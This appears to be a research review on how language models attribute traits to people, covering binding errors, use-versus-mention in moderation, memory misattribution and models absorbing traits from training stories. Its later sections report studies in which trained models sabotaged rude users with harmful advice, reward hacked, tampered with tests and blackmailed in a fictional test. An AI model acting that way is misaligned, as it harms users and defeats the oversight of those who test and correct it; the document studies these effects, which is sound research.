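When a prompt describes many people, their order becomes an unreliable guide to which trait belongs to whom. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They found that a model can use three signals to answer what Ann loves. A positional signal indicates that the answer is in the second pair. A lexical signal identifies the item paired with "Ann". A third signal, which they call reflexive, points directly to the word "pie". They separated the three by copying activations from a prompt in which each signal would lead to a different answer.

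Their mathematical description of the result gives each pair i a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the pairs that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate, and the w terms are the signals' weights. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centered on i_P with spread σ. The lexical and reflexive signals each favor a single pair, while the positional signal also favors pairs near i_P.

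In lists of 20, the spread was small at both ends and large in the middle, where the positional signal alone accounted for only about 20 percent of the model's behavior. Many other answers came from pairs close to the one indicated by the positional signal. The full formula matched one small model's answer probabilities with a score of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone. Adding 10,000 tokens of filler nearly eliminated the same model's positional signal for the first half of the list, except for the first item, and weakened its lexical signal.

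Binding failures should therefore become more common as a text gets longer and mentions more people. When a model gives a trait to the wrong person, that person should often be someone mentioned near the trait's actual owner.

### Information that the model has but does not use

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) is the binding study closest to the human experiments. It uses 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters, with four sentences about each character's behavior that imply one of 15 traits, such as honest or patient. Bogdan and Lindsey trained a probe, a simple program that predicts the trait from a model's activations. In a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, the probe identified a character's trait almost perfectly from the activations on that character's own description, and usually from those on the next character's description.

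If Alice is patient and Bob comes next, information about Alice's patience is present while the model processes the text about Bob. But the model encodes "the current person is patient" and "the previous person is patient" in largely separate ways, which helps keep the model from attributing Alice's patience to Bob.

In further experiments with lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", altering the activations at Alice's words changed the model's answer about who was tall. Altering the second code, which carries information about Alice at Bob's words, did not change that answer. The model used this code only to relate neighbors to each other, for example to judge whether they had opposite traits. Detecting a trait at another person's words with a probe is therefore not evidence that the model attributes the trait to that person.

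Bogdan and Lindsey also had the user and the assistant take turns describing characters. In one version, both speakers described themselves too, and the model handled their traits much like the characters' traits. But the probe tested for each trait in connection with the person who had it. To detect transference, it would have to test whether the model's representation of a user who describes Alice as patient also includes patience.

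Models can still fail at binding with some sentence structures. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", in which one word has to carry facts about two people. The 32-billion-weight model scored barely above chance, and several much larger models often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded, and most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. The sentence "Weber reported and Klein committed the fraud" has the same structure, so it would be a good test of whether a model confuses the reporter with the offender.

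Models sometimes mix up who has what even after encoding it correctly. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 open models lists of eight names with a task for each, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one name. In the 14 models that made enough mistakes to analyze, a probe could recover the correct task from the activations in about 32 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 12.5 percent for picking one of the eight at random. When the researchers steered the activations toward the probe's prediction, accuracy rose by an average of 17 points in eight models. The best of the 16 models, with 14 billion weights, answered 98 percent of the questions correctly, so a list this short need not cause many errors.

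The same kind of error matters more when a model can act. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes models that chose the right tool for sending an email but sent the email to the wrong Alex. Every model family in the study made this kind of error, and none chose the wrong tool.

### A direct test of transference

No published study appears to have run the transference experiment on a language model. The closest is *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), in which five models and two groups of people judged a physician who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. A physician who reports fraud is describing someone else's dishonesty, so transference should make the physician seem less honest.

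Both people and models preferred the physician who reported fraud to the one who kept quiet. On a six-point scale, one group of people rated the physician's moral character 1.23 points higher when the physician reported, and the models rated it 0.62 to 2.61 points higher. This fits reasoned inference, because reporting fraud is honest and keeping quiet is questionable. People also saw more hostility in the physician who reported, while the models' hostility ratings showed small or inconsistent changes. However, the large gain in ratings from doing the right thing could hide a small transference effect. Detecting that effect would require a test in which the physician has no choice about what to report.

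A direct test could adapt the names experiment by Ramos and colleagues. Each prompt would introduce several invented people, with one sentence for each that implies a different trait without naming it. The sentences would come in three versions:

- The actor describes the act: "Paul said that he can speak three languages."
- A communicator describes it: "Paul said that his friend Isaac can speak three languages."
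- Chance supplies the name: "A computer drew the name Paul and, separately, the sentence 'Isaac can speak three languages.'"

The experimenter would ask the model to rate each person on each trait, in a new conversation each time. Models may give everyone a polite middle score, so the experimenter should also measure the probability of the trait word after "Paul is". The comparison would use two prompts that contain the same people and remarks but switch who passed on which remark:

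T = log p("intelligent" | Paul passed on the remark) − log p("intelligent" | someone else did)

Both prompts contain the remark, so general leakage from it largely cancels out. If the probabilities were 0.012 and 0.010 (invented numbers), T would be about 0.18, meaning passing on the remark made "intelligent" 20 percent more likely for Paul. The experimenter would average T over many names and traits, and vary the order of the remarks so that Paul's distance from the question did not affect the result.

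A positive T for communicators would show that the trait had moved toward the describer, but not why. Other results would help to separate the explanations:

| Result | Association | Binding failure | Reasoned inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| T when chance supplies the name | stays positive | stays positive | falls to about zero |
| Answer to "Who speaks three languages?" | Isaac | often Paul | Isaac |
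| Effect of more people and longer text | little change | larger T | little change |
| Isaac's own rating when Paul's rises | stays high | falls | stays high |

The random version is the most important, but a model might overlook the statement about the computer, so the experimenter should ask it whether Paul chose the sentence. If the model answers correctly and T remains positive, reasoned inference is a poor explanation. If T is positive only when Paul chose what to say, the model is probably treating his choice as evidence about him, as a thoughtful listener might.

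More than one explanation could be right, and which ones are right could vary by model. Association might also determine the result when the binding signals are weak. T would then grow with the length of the text even though association was partly responsible. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that, across 385 trait scales, the way a language model organizes traits internally matches the structure found in millions of human impressions of personality. Internal measurements could help here, because an experimenter could check whether the model's representation of Paul moves toward intelligence even when its answers don't change.

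The experimenter could also state some traits outright, as in "Paul said that his friend Isaac is intelligent". Stating traits outright nearly eliminated transference in Orghian's participants, but it should not weaken transference in models if co-occurrence is the cause.

Running such a test thousands of times would cost little, but repeated answers from one model mostly show how that model responds to a particular set of sentences, so they can't be treated like answers from different people. A convincing study would need a few hundred different acts, with names rotated among them, and several models, including the large ones that now make few binding errors in short texts.

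## Quoted words, narrators and users

A reader of the sentence "Paul said that his friend Isaac can speak three languages" has to distinguish Paul from what he reports. Content moderation provides the most evidence on whether models do this. Platforms use models to find hateful and false posts, and people who object to such posts often repeat the words in them. A system that flags the objection has treated the repeated words as the objector's own.

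### Quoting hate in order to oppose it

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied counterspeech, which is writing that challenges hateful or false claims. They examined 1,826 pairs of harmful posts and replies. For example, one post described a COVID vaccine as an experimental gene therapy, and the reply called that description inaccurate. The longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.44 words, so the replies usually repeated part of what they opposed.

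In the first task, the models decided whether a text used harmful language or only mentioned it. In the second, they made the decision a platform needs, classifying the text as hate speech or not or, in a separate test, as misinformation or not.

GPT-4, the best model in the study, mistook mention for use in 20 percent of the replies to hate and 23 percent of the replies to misinformation. It made the opposite mistake only about 4 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo mistook mention for use in only 8 percent of the replies to misinformation, but it also classified half of the false posts as mentions. A low rate of one error can therefore mean that a model favors one answer, not that it can distinguish use from mention.

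In the second task, GPT-4 flagged 8.9 percent of the replies to hate as hateful and 10.2 percent of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Perspective, an older moderation tool, flagged 21 percent of the replies to hate as attacks on people's identity. One misinformation detector flagged 98 percent of the replies, so it was probably reacting to the topic.

The two errors tended to occur together. GPT-4 flagged 15.8 percent of the replies that it had wrongly classified as use in the first task, and 4.5 percent of the others. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that the first error leads to the second, although a confusingly written reply could cause both. GPT-4 still labeled 84 percent of the misclassified replies harmless, so it could apparently detect disapproval without classifying the quoted words correctly.

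Particular words seem to have caused many of the errors. GPT-4 flagged 12 percent of the replies about hatred of Jews, but only about 1 percent of those about hatred of women or migrants. It was more likely to flag corrections that contained "vaccine" or "mRNA", and less likely to flag those with "fake" or "lies". This fits a co-occurrence explanation, in which some words appear so often in harmful posts that they outweigh the rest of the sentence. But the replies about different groups also differed in other ways, so the words may not be the only cause.

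GPT-4 flagged replies that contained quotation marks more often than replies that did not. For replies to misinformation, the rates were 25 and 10 percent. For replies to hate speech, they were 29 and 7 percent, but the 29 percent appears to be two replies out of seven. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the original is especially harsh. If so, the harsher words may be causing the model to flag the replies.

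These results are only indirect evidence about transference. The models judged texts, and a model can flag a reply without representing its writer as hateful. A system that reacts to a slur will do so whoever wrote it, whereas the strict human tests measure whether a trait attaches to one person more than to another. Counterspeech also expresses a stance that a model can misread, unlike Mary's neutral remark about Adam.

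### Teaching the distinction

Gligorić and colleagues then tried to correct GPT-4 through its prompt. They defined use and mention, and stated that mentioning harmful language does not make a text harmful. They also gave worked examples and told the model to reason step by step, first deciding whether the text used or mentioned the language and then whether it was harmful.

| Addition to the prompt | Replies to hate flagged | Hateful posts caught | Replies to misinformation flagged | False posts caught |
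|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Examples only | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| Definition and instruction only | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| Everything, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The full prompt removed more than four-fifths of the false alarms about hate speech and more than half of those about misinformation. For every 100 replies and 100 hateful posts, the platform would wrongly flag about seven fewer replies but miss about two more hateful posts. If hateful posts were ten times as common as replies, it would miss about 24 more of them for the same seven replies.

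The gain for hate speech is probably based on few examples. False alarms fell by 43.48, 39.13 and 82.61 percent, exactly the reductions you would get if 23 errors fell to 13, 14 and 4. The misinformation results appear to be based on more errors and also show a gain, so the gain for hate speech is likely real, though its size is uncertain.

Definitions help more with some kinds of borrowed language than with others. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested models on 300 social media posts containing slurs that the groups they target have partly reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

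A reclaimed slur is harder to interpret than a quotation, because the speaker is using the word themselves. Whether it expresses pride or contempt depends on who the speaker is, and the post may not include that information. The words around a quotation usually show that it belongs to someone else, so a model that attends to them has the information to attribute it correctly.

### Tests of newer models

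GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, and their error rates are now mainly of historical interest. A later study, *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), found that some small models did even worse. It used HateCheck, a collection of short sentences that includes statements quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. Llama 3, the best model in the comparison, misclassified 93.75 percent of these statements as hateful. Performance improved when the prompt explained that statements can be offensive without being hateful.

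By September 2026, models did much better on HateCheck as a whole. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran all 3,728 test sentences through four current models, including versions of DeepSeek and GLM. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless sentences equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of hateful sentences caught + share of harmless sentences passed) / 2

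The scores ranged from 0.953 to 0.966. The lowest-scoring model can have flagged at most 2 × (1 − 0.953), or 9.4 percent, of the harmless sentences, and that many only if it caught every hateful one. It could therefore have wrongly flagged nearly all quotations only if they made up no more than a tenth of the harmless sentences. False-alarm rates differed between groups largely because the test includes reclaimed slurs for only some of them.

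An average can still hide a consistent failure. Wang and Song changed only the name of the group in hateful sentences and found that two of the four models missed those about women more often than those about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. An experimenter could test quotation the same way, by keeping a hateful phrase fixed and changing only whether the writer asserts, reports or condemns it.

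Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built such a test in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. It includes 72 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence uses a slur as an insult and the other repeats the slur while condemning the insult. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly, so a model that flagged every slur would label half the sentences correctly but get no credit.

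The best of five simple classifiers labeled 93 percent of the sentences correctly but only 82 percent of the pairs. A large language model labeled every pair correctly, but it had helped create the test and had seen the design. The sentences were also short and followed fixed patterns. The perfect score shows that a capable model can make the distinction when the cues are clear, but it gives little idea of how often the model would succeed with ordinary posts.

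Ordinary posts are much harder. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had annotators label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. Among the harmless tweets they examined that had received high hate scores, some quoted or mentioned hate, but more were merely rude. These errors came from classifiers trained specifically to detect hate. GPT-5.1 caught most hateful tweets only by flagging a great many harmless ones, but Tonneau and colleagues did not trace its errors to quotation.

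Part of the difference between the two settings is due to how rare hate speech is. Only 0.29 percent of the tweets were hateful, or 290 in every 100,000. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model catches 90 percent of those and flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 261 hateful tweets and 997 harmless ones, so about four out of five flags would be wrong even though its balanced accuracy was almost 0.95. Some of the wrongly flagged tweets could be from people objecting to hate.

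### When a summary drops the source

A model can also lose track of speakers when it summarizes them. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM a task from newsroom research. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, mostly news articles and legal papers. They asked each tool five questions, from very broad to very specific, and gave it 10, 100 or 300 of the documents, though ChatGPT could take no more than 100.

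Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. The tools rarely invented people or numbers. More often they added confident remarks about a document's purpose or audience, or presented somebody's opinion as fact. In one case, a tool turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. Sometimes a tool hedged with a phrase such as "is seen as" but left out who held that view.

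Losing a source in this way differs from transference because the senator's opinion isn't attributed to another person. The tool itself states the opinion as fact, which turns a mention of the opinion into a use of it.

The missing attribution could still lead someone else to credit the claim to the wrong person. If a journalist publishes the summary in a signed article without restoring the senator's name, readers will reasonably take the claim to be the journalist's own, even though the tool never confused the two people.

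The answers do not show whether the tools lost track of the speaker while processing the text or left the name out while generating the answer. A follow-up question, such as "Who holds this opinion?", would help distinguish these cases. If a tool correctly names the senator, it had the information but did not use it in its first answer. Similarly, the models in *Legible Failures* sometimes encoded the right answer but gave a wrong one.

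Forty answers are also too few for a precise error rate. If the answers are independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 45 percent. NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers, made errors in 13 percent of them, compared with 40 percent for each of the other two tools. A gap this large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time if all three were equally reliable. Hagar and colleagues present the results as a guide to the kinds of errors journalists will meet, which is sensible because one person coded all the answers and the documents covered a single topic.

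### Two people with the same name

Some assistants store facts from past conversations and add the relevant ones to the prompt when the user returns. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) checked what such a memory system retrieves before the model writes anything. This matters because a model may answer correctly by luck even when its prompt contains a fact about the wrong person.

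One of their tests used LoCoMo, a public set of ten long conversations in which several speakers share a first name. They put all the conversations into one store and asked about those speakers. In 54.3 percent of cases, the prompt contained a fact from a namesake's conversation. Restricting the search to the person asked about reduced this to 30.1 percent.

These figures measure what reached the prompt, and errors in the prompt do not always reach the answer. In a separate experiment with outdated facts, one small model repeated the outdated fact in 45 of the 154 cases where the prompt contained one, and a smaller model did so in 67. Combining ten unrelated conversations also creates more confusion than most users would meet, though many people know two people with the same name.

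They also tried a method for choosing between people who match the same name. In simplified form, it gives each candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

score = 1 × (1 if the person is in the conversation, otherwise 0) + 1 × (strength of association with those who are) + 0.25 × (recency)

probability = exp(score / 0.5) / (sum of exp(score / 0.5) over all candidates)

Suppose the store contains Alex Chen and Alex Novak, who differ only in that Chen is in the conversation. Chen's score is one point higher, which makes Chen exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as Novak and gives Chen a probability of 88 percent. In a benchmark of artificial messages, the method reduced the share of prompts containing a fact about the wrong person from 12.1 to 3.2 percent.

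It could not help with LoCoMo, because the store listed both Johns as "john". The system therefore treated them as one person who had said everything either of them had said, which left only one candidate to choose from.

A different experiment tested whether models file facts under the right person. Each fact receives a key that identifies a person or project and a property, such as the time of Alex's standup meeting. A new value with the same key replaces the old one. Four models with 3 to 14 billion weights assigned keys to about 1,270 messages and misfiled between 13 and 93 of them. Every error was in the property rather than the person or project, often because the model confused a meeting with its room.

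The models in the second experiment tracked people perfectly, while the store in the first mixed them up more than half the time. These results are compatible because confusing two people who share a name is a different error from attributing a trait to the person who described it. The store can't distinguish the two Johns, even if neither described the other, and giving each an identification number would fix this. Numbers wouldn't help with Mary and Adam, who already have different names. A model that calls Mary apathetic has mistaken her role in the remark. The Copilot error was also of this kind, since the reporter and the defendants did not share a name.

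However, the perfect record is only weak evidence that models avoid blaming communicators, because the messages followed simple patterns that each named a single person or project, such as an announcement that a meeting with Alex had moved. A harder test would use messages such as "Mary told me that Adam has stopped going to the gym", where the model has to file the fact under one of two named people and could wrongly choose Mary.

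Users often talk to an assistant about their relatives and colleagues, so memory systems also need to store facts about people who are not present without attaching them to the user. If a system recorded a brother's gambling as the user's, the error could return in every later conversation. On the artificial benchmark, a strict filter that returned only facts about the person in the conversation eliminated wrong-person facts, but it found just 2 percent of the facts about third parties.

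### Impressions of the person writing

A model may also form something like an impression of the user. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) looked for such impressions in terms of warmth and competence, the two dimensions psychologists often use to describe first impressions. Warmth is whether someone seems to mean well, and competence is whether they seem able to carry out their intentions.

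When a message was followed by the direct question "What is your impression of me?", three small open models gave the intended answer on warmth 48 to 52 percent of the time, roughly the rate for guessing. They tended to call everybody warm and competent. When asked about the author of a text instead, they were correct 62 to 81 percent of the time, perhaps because there was no user to flatter.

Deas and McKeown therefore looked at the models' activations. They combined 131 words related to warmth with 104 related to competence, and had each model write messages from users with those traits, such as a user who is "friendly and meticulous". This produced 274,830 messages per model. They then fed the messages back into the model and trained probes to predict the original traits from its activations. A linear probe of this kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

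warmth score = w₁ × activation₁ + w₂ × activation₂ + … + constant

A high score means that the message resembles those from users the model simulated as warm. The best probes reached 75 to 90 out of 100 for warmth and 75 to 85 for competence, and generally outperformed a program that only counted words. Human judges comparing pairs of messages also mostly agreed with the intended traits, so the models represented warmth much as people understand it.

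The scores predicted how the models answered real users. In 2,000 messages from actual conversations, users with higher scores on both dimensions received answers that another model rated as better. Users with low competence scores received more hedging. For one Llama model, users with a competence probability of 1 received an estimated 31 percent as many hedging words as users with a probability of 0, after controlling for the length of the message and the answer (coefficient −1.18, exp(−1.18) ≈ 0.31). These are correlations, and a vague question could both lower the score and justify a hedged answer.

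The models wrote the messages to display the user's own traits. One cold user, for example, asked what the point was of even talking to the assistant. That rudeness is the user's own act, so a low warmth score from the probes resembles ordinary inference about an actor rather than transference. The method does not distinguish a cruel user from a kind user who describes someone else's cruelty.

Deas and McKeown varied the style of texts while keeping the content about the same, comparing African American Language with the English typical of white Americans. The African American Language versions scored much lower for competence and slightly lower for warmth on the probes. The way a message is written can therefore change the model's impression even when its content stays nearly constant, and here the change follows a racial stereotype. Deas and McKeown did not run the reverse comparison, varying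 the person described while keeping the style constant.

That experiment could compare two users who send otherwise identical messages, one asking for help with a birthday card for a brother who is generous to everyone, the other for a brother who is cruel to everyone. A lower warmth score for the second user would be a first sign of transference, but it could also mean that the probe had detected the word "cruel" without the model linking it to the user. To check, a third user could ask for a spelling correction in a stranger's sentence about a cruel brother. A probe that only detects the word should score this user as low as the one writing to the cruel brother.

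### Narrators who are also actors

Other studies explicitly asked models to judge the writer. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models rated who was more to blame, from 1 for the writer to 5 for the other people. The study included only disputes on which human votes averaged 3, so a rating below 3 meant that a model was harder on the writer than people were.

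GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick tended to blame the author, whether or not they were playing a character with a particular age, nationality or political outlook. Qwen3 more often blamed the others. The tendency could be slight. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without a character, 0.14 below the midpoint of 3.

Llama's result was also sensitive to the order in which the prompt listed the two parties' actions. When Liu and colleagues reversed that order, Llama's average rose from 2.71 to 3.05, while GPT-4o's fell from 2.72 to 2.59. Llama's apparent bias against authors may therefore have been partly an effect of the order.

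These authors took part in the disputes they described, so blaming them differs from blaming someone merely for describing another person's behavior. A model that blames an author for shouting at a sister is judging what the author did. Authors also reveal more of their own thoughts than of the other person's, which gives a critical reader more to object to. And a sensible reader might allow for people's tendency to tell such stories in their own favor.

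Changing the narrator would isolate the effect of telling the story. If A and B had the dispute, an experimenter could give the model the same facts from A or from a neighbor who merely overheard them:

narration effect = blame for A when A tells the story − blame for A when the neighbor tells it

A positive result would mean that telling the story itself attracts blame, but this would not quite be transference, since A is still one of the actors. The neighbor is a cleaner test because the neighbor only describes the act. If neighbors are randomly assigned to report a selfish or a generous act, and those who report the selfish act seem more selfish, then the trait has transferred to them.

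Liu and colleagues varied the point of view by telling the model to imagine being either the narrator or the opponent. GPT-4o's average was 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the opponent, so in each role it shifted blame toward the other side. This shows that a model will favor the character it is playing, but the text had the same author throughout, so the experiment did not test how the model would judge a story told by someone else.

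The whistleblower study by Wu and Dreher comes closer, because its central figure, Dr. Bauer, either reports a colleague's fraudulent billing or keeps silent about it. The four versions of the story differ in whether Bauer becomes a communicator, but both doctors and the fraud appear in all of them, so co-occurrence alone should affect Bauer's ratings about equally in each.

People rated Bauer's self-interest 0.80 points lower on the six-point scale when Bauer spoke up, and the five models rated it 0.31 to 3.07 points lower. Transference should have raised these ratings, because the fraudulent billing that Bauer reported suggests self-interest. As with the ratings of moral character, though, whatever people and models inferred from Bauer's decision to speak up could hide a small transference effect.

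People saw Bauer as more hostile. Hostility would explain why Bauer might want to expose a colleague, so people have reason to consider it. This increase is easier to mistake for transference, because it looks as though Bauer picked up some of the misdeed's unpleasantness by reporting it, but padding a bill implies a different trait.

The models' ratings showed less suspicion than people's. All five models rated Bauer as more helpful after the disclosure, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, whereas people's helpfulness ratings did not change. In people, higher ratings for hostile motives went with lower ratings for moral character, and this relationship was weaker in four of the models. The difference between people and models concerns how they judge the motives for reporting, so it provides little evidence about whether a described trait transfers to the reporter.

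In the version where Bauer goes to a newspaper, the journalist would be a better test of that question. The journalist presumably wrote up what Bauer disclosed, without committing the fraud or deciding to expose a colleague. The study asked only for ratings of Bauer, but an experimenter could name the journalist and ask people and models how honest that person seems. The experimenter could then compare those ratings with ratings of a journalist whose editor had randomly assigned them a story about an honest doctor.

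## Traits a model takes on from characters it is trained on

If developers train a model to write about a character, the model itself may start to behave like that character. The equivalent in people would be Mary voting less often after years of talking about Adam, whatever her colleague thinks of her.

Evidence that a model has taken on a trait in its own behavior is not evidence that it wrongly ascribes traits to other people, and the reverse also holds. A model that starts giving harmful advice may still judge reporters and gossips fairly, and one that mistakes a reporter for a criminal may otherwise behave well.

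### Sabotage learned from dialogue

*Story Imprinting* (2026) has the most direct experiments on whether models take on characters' traits. Language models generated thousands of short stories for the experiments, first writing a dialogue between two people and then adding narration. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the assistant replies with one, so the assistant is the narrator. All the characters are human.

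In the first experiment, the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 6,000 stories, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 contained sabotage. In the sabotage stories, a helper gives good advice until the other person insults them, then stays friendly but gives subtly harmful advice. The narration doesn't comment on the sabotage, so the stories don't endorse it. After training, another model played a user asking for advice on matters such as medication and home repairs, which were unlike the topics in the stories.

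After training on 100 sabotage stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Without any sabotage stories, the rate with a rude user was 0.9 percent. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 gave harmful advice to rude users 5 percent of the time without any sabotage stories, 18.6 percent after 100, and 59.9 percent after 2,000.

Some of this may have been appeasement, in which a model drops good advice because the user is angry. The researchers ran a second test in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice, and the user then asked the model to choose between a safe and an unsafe option. For example, a user who had reacted badly to a related painkiller asked whether to take ibuprofen. After training on 2,000 sabotage stories, GPT-4.1 recommended the unsafe option 8 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the scenario, but it almost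 never did so after training on 100. The sabotage clearly transferred, but for GPT-4.1 the evidence that 100 stories are enough comes from the first test, where sabotage is harder to distinguish from appeasement.

### Preferences learned from narration

In the second experiment, the helpers gave competent advice about both spreadsheets and emotional problems, and only the narration hinted at their preference. For example, a helper's fingers might pause over the keyboard when someone mentioned a spreadsheet. Two models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any in which the narration stated a preference. After training on 4,000 stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose between two tasks at a time. The table gives the average probability of choosing the first kind of task.

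| Stories used in training | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Helper shows no preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

Stories about Latin and botany produced a similar result. Kimi-K2.6 chose Latin 81 percent of the time when the helpers in the stories had seemed to like it and 22 percent when they had seemed to dislike it. GPT-4.1 also picked up a liking for spreadsheets, but neutral stories alone made it much less likely to choose them, so its results provide little evidence about whether it picks up dislikes too.

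In the sabotage experiment, the model could imitate what the helpers did. Here no helper turned down a spreadsheet task, so the model's choice was new behavior. *Story Imprinting* presents this as evidence against surface pattern matching. The result rules out copied phrases, but a simple association could still explain it. The stories repeatedly put spreadsheets next to signs of discomfort, so the model may have learned that spreadsheets are unpleasant without connecting this to any character. A test could use stories in which helpful characters dislike spreadsheets and dismissive characters like them, so that spreadsheets appear equally often with both moods.

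### Characters that resemble the assistant

The researchers used this kind of design to study behavior. They trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half about helpful, polite characters and half about a contrasting type, such as dismissive ones. When someone told them not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters about crows. A second set of stories swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. As in the strict human memory tests, the two pairings being compared were equally frequent.

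The assistant adopted the helpful character's behavior in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 percent. The difference was smallest when the contrasting character was polite but asked for help instead of giving it, at about 30 percent for the helper and 20 percent for the help-seeker. In all five comparisons, the assistant adopted the more similar character's behavior more often, a pattern the researchers call the affinity effect. They also found it with GPT-4.1, at lower rates, and with characters who talked like pirates or in Shakespearean English after an insult.

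The model had learned both behaviors. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, it favored the dismissive character's animal instead. In another experiment, the contrasting character was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply in French. As the researchers added these features to the model's instructions, the model generally adopted more of that character's behavior and less of the other's.

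*Story Imprinting* found that even an incidental detail could affect how often a model adopted a character's behavior. The researchers changed only the university names on mugs, sweatshirts and diplomas in one set of stories. GPT-4.1 adopted the behavior of helpers associated with elite universities in 49.6 percent of conversations, and of those associated with other universities in 21.7 percent. The paper suggests that the model represents the assistant as similar to people from elite universities. Alternatively, "Harvard" may be a stronger cue than "Wichita State" because it appears more often in the model's training data.

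Moral views also transferred, though less clearly. GPT-4.1 favored putting future generations first in 54.8 percent of its free-form answers when characters from elite universities had argued for that view, compared with 21.1 percent when they had argued for helping people alive today. But when GPT-4.1 had to choose between charities, training on stories that assigned universities at random raised its preference for the future-focused one from 16.3 to 69.2 percent. Most of the shift in charity choices therefore didn't depend on which characters held the view.

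### A model that never told the stories

The researchers also trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which its developers had not yet trained to act as an assistant. They gave it the stories as plain documents rather than as an assistant's replies to a user. They then used sample dialogues to make the model play either a helpful assistant or Fred, an irritable friend who would rather watch television than answer questions.

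The helpful assistant favored the helper's behavior in all five comparisons. Fred favored the dismissive and sarcastic characters over the helper, but favored the helper over characters who asked for help or worked through problems as equals. These effects were much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary training text, as a developer would.

The result weakens the analogy with transference. Mary seems apathetic because she described Adam, but Fred and the helpful assistant took on behavior from characters they resembled, without having told the stories.

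### Documents about AI systems

Language models also learn from descriptions of AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether such descriptions affect behavior in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose, for example by tampering with the tests that grade a program. Some of the training documents described Anthropic's Claude as prone to reward hacking and others described it as never doing so, but none contained examples of the behavior.

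In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, adding documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted badly or well. They then measured how often the models chose the bad option in similar situations.

| Test | No added documents | AI described as behaving badly | AI described as behaving well |
|---|---|---|---|
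| Reward hacking, largest model of Hu and colleagues | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Bad choices, questions with matching documents | 45% | 51% | 9% |
| Bad choices, other questions | 40% | 40% | 6% |

Description alone can therefore change a model's behavior. Bad examples had modest effects, which in the experiment by Tice and colleagues did not extend to questions without matching documents. Good examples had much larger effects in that experiment. Neither study isolated the effect of endorsement, which would require comparing documents that approve of misconduct with documents that condemn the same misconduct.

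Later training usually weakened the bad effects. Hu and colleagues found that realistic training as an assistant removed nearly all the increase in deception and test tampering, but some smaller increases in reward hacking and flattery remained. In the main experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on bad examples ended up behaving better than the model with no added documents. They suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. But some of the harm lasted when they added the bad examples only near the end of initial training.

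The good effects lasted longer. After the same assistant training, and with an instruction to be helpful and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model without added documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reduced a Claude model's rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65 to 19 percent by using stories about admirable AI systems and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. In related experiments, the benefits of documents about those principles lasted through further training by reward.

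### Knowing about a trait without having it

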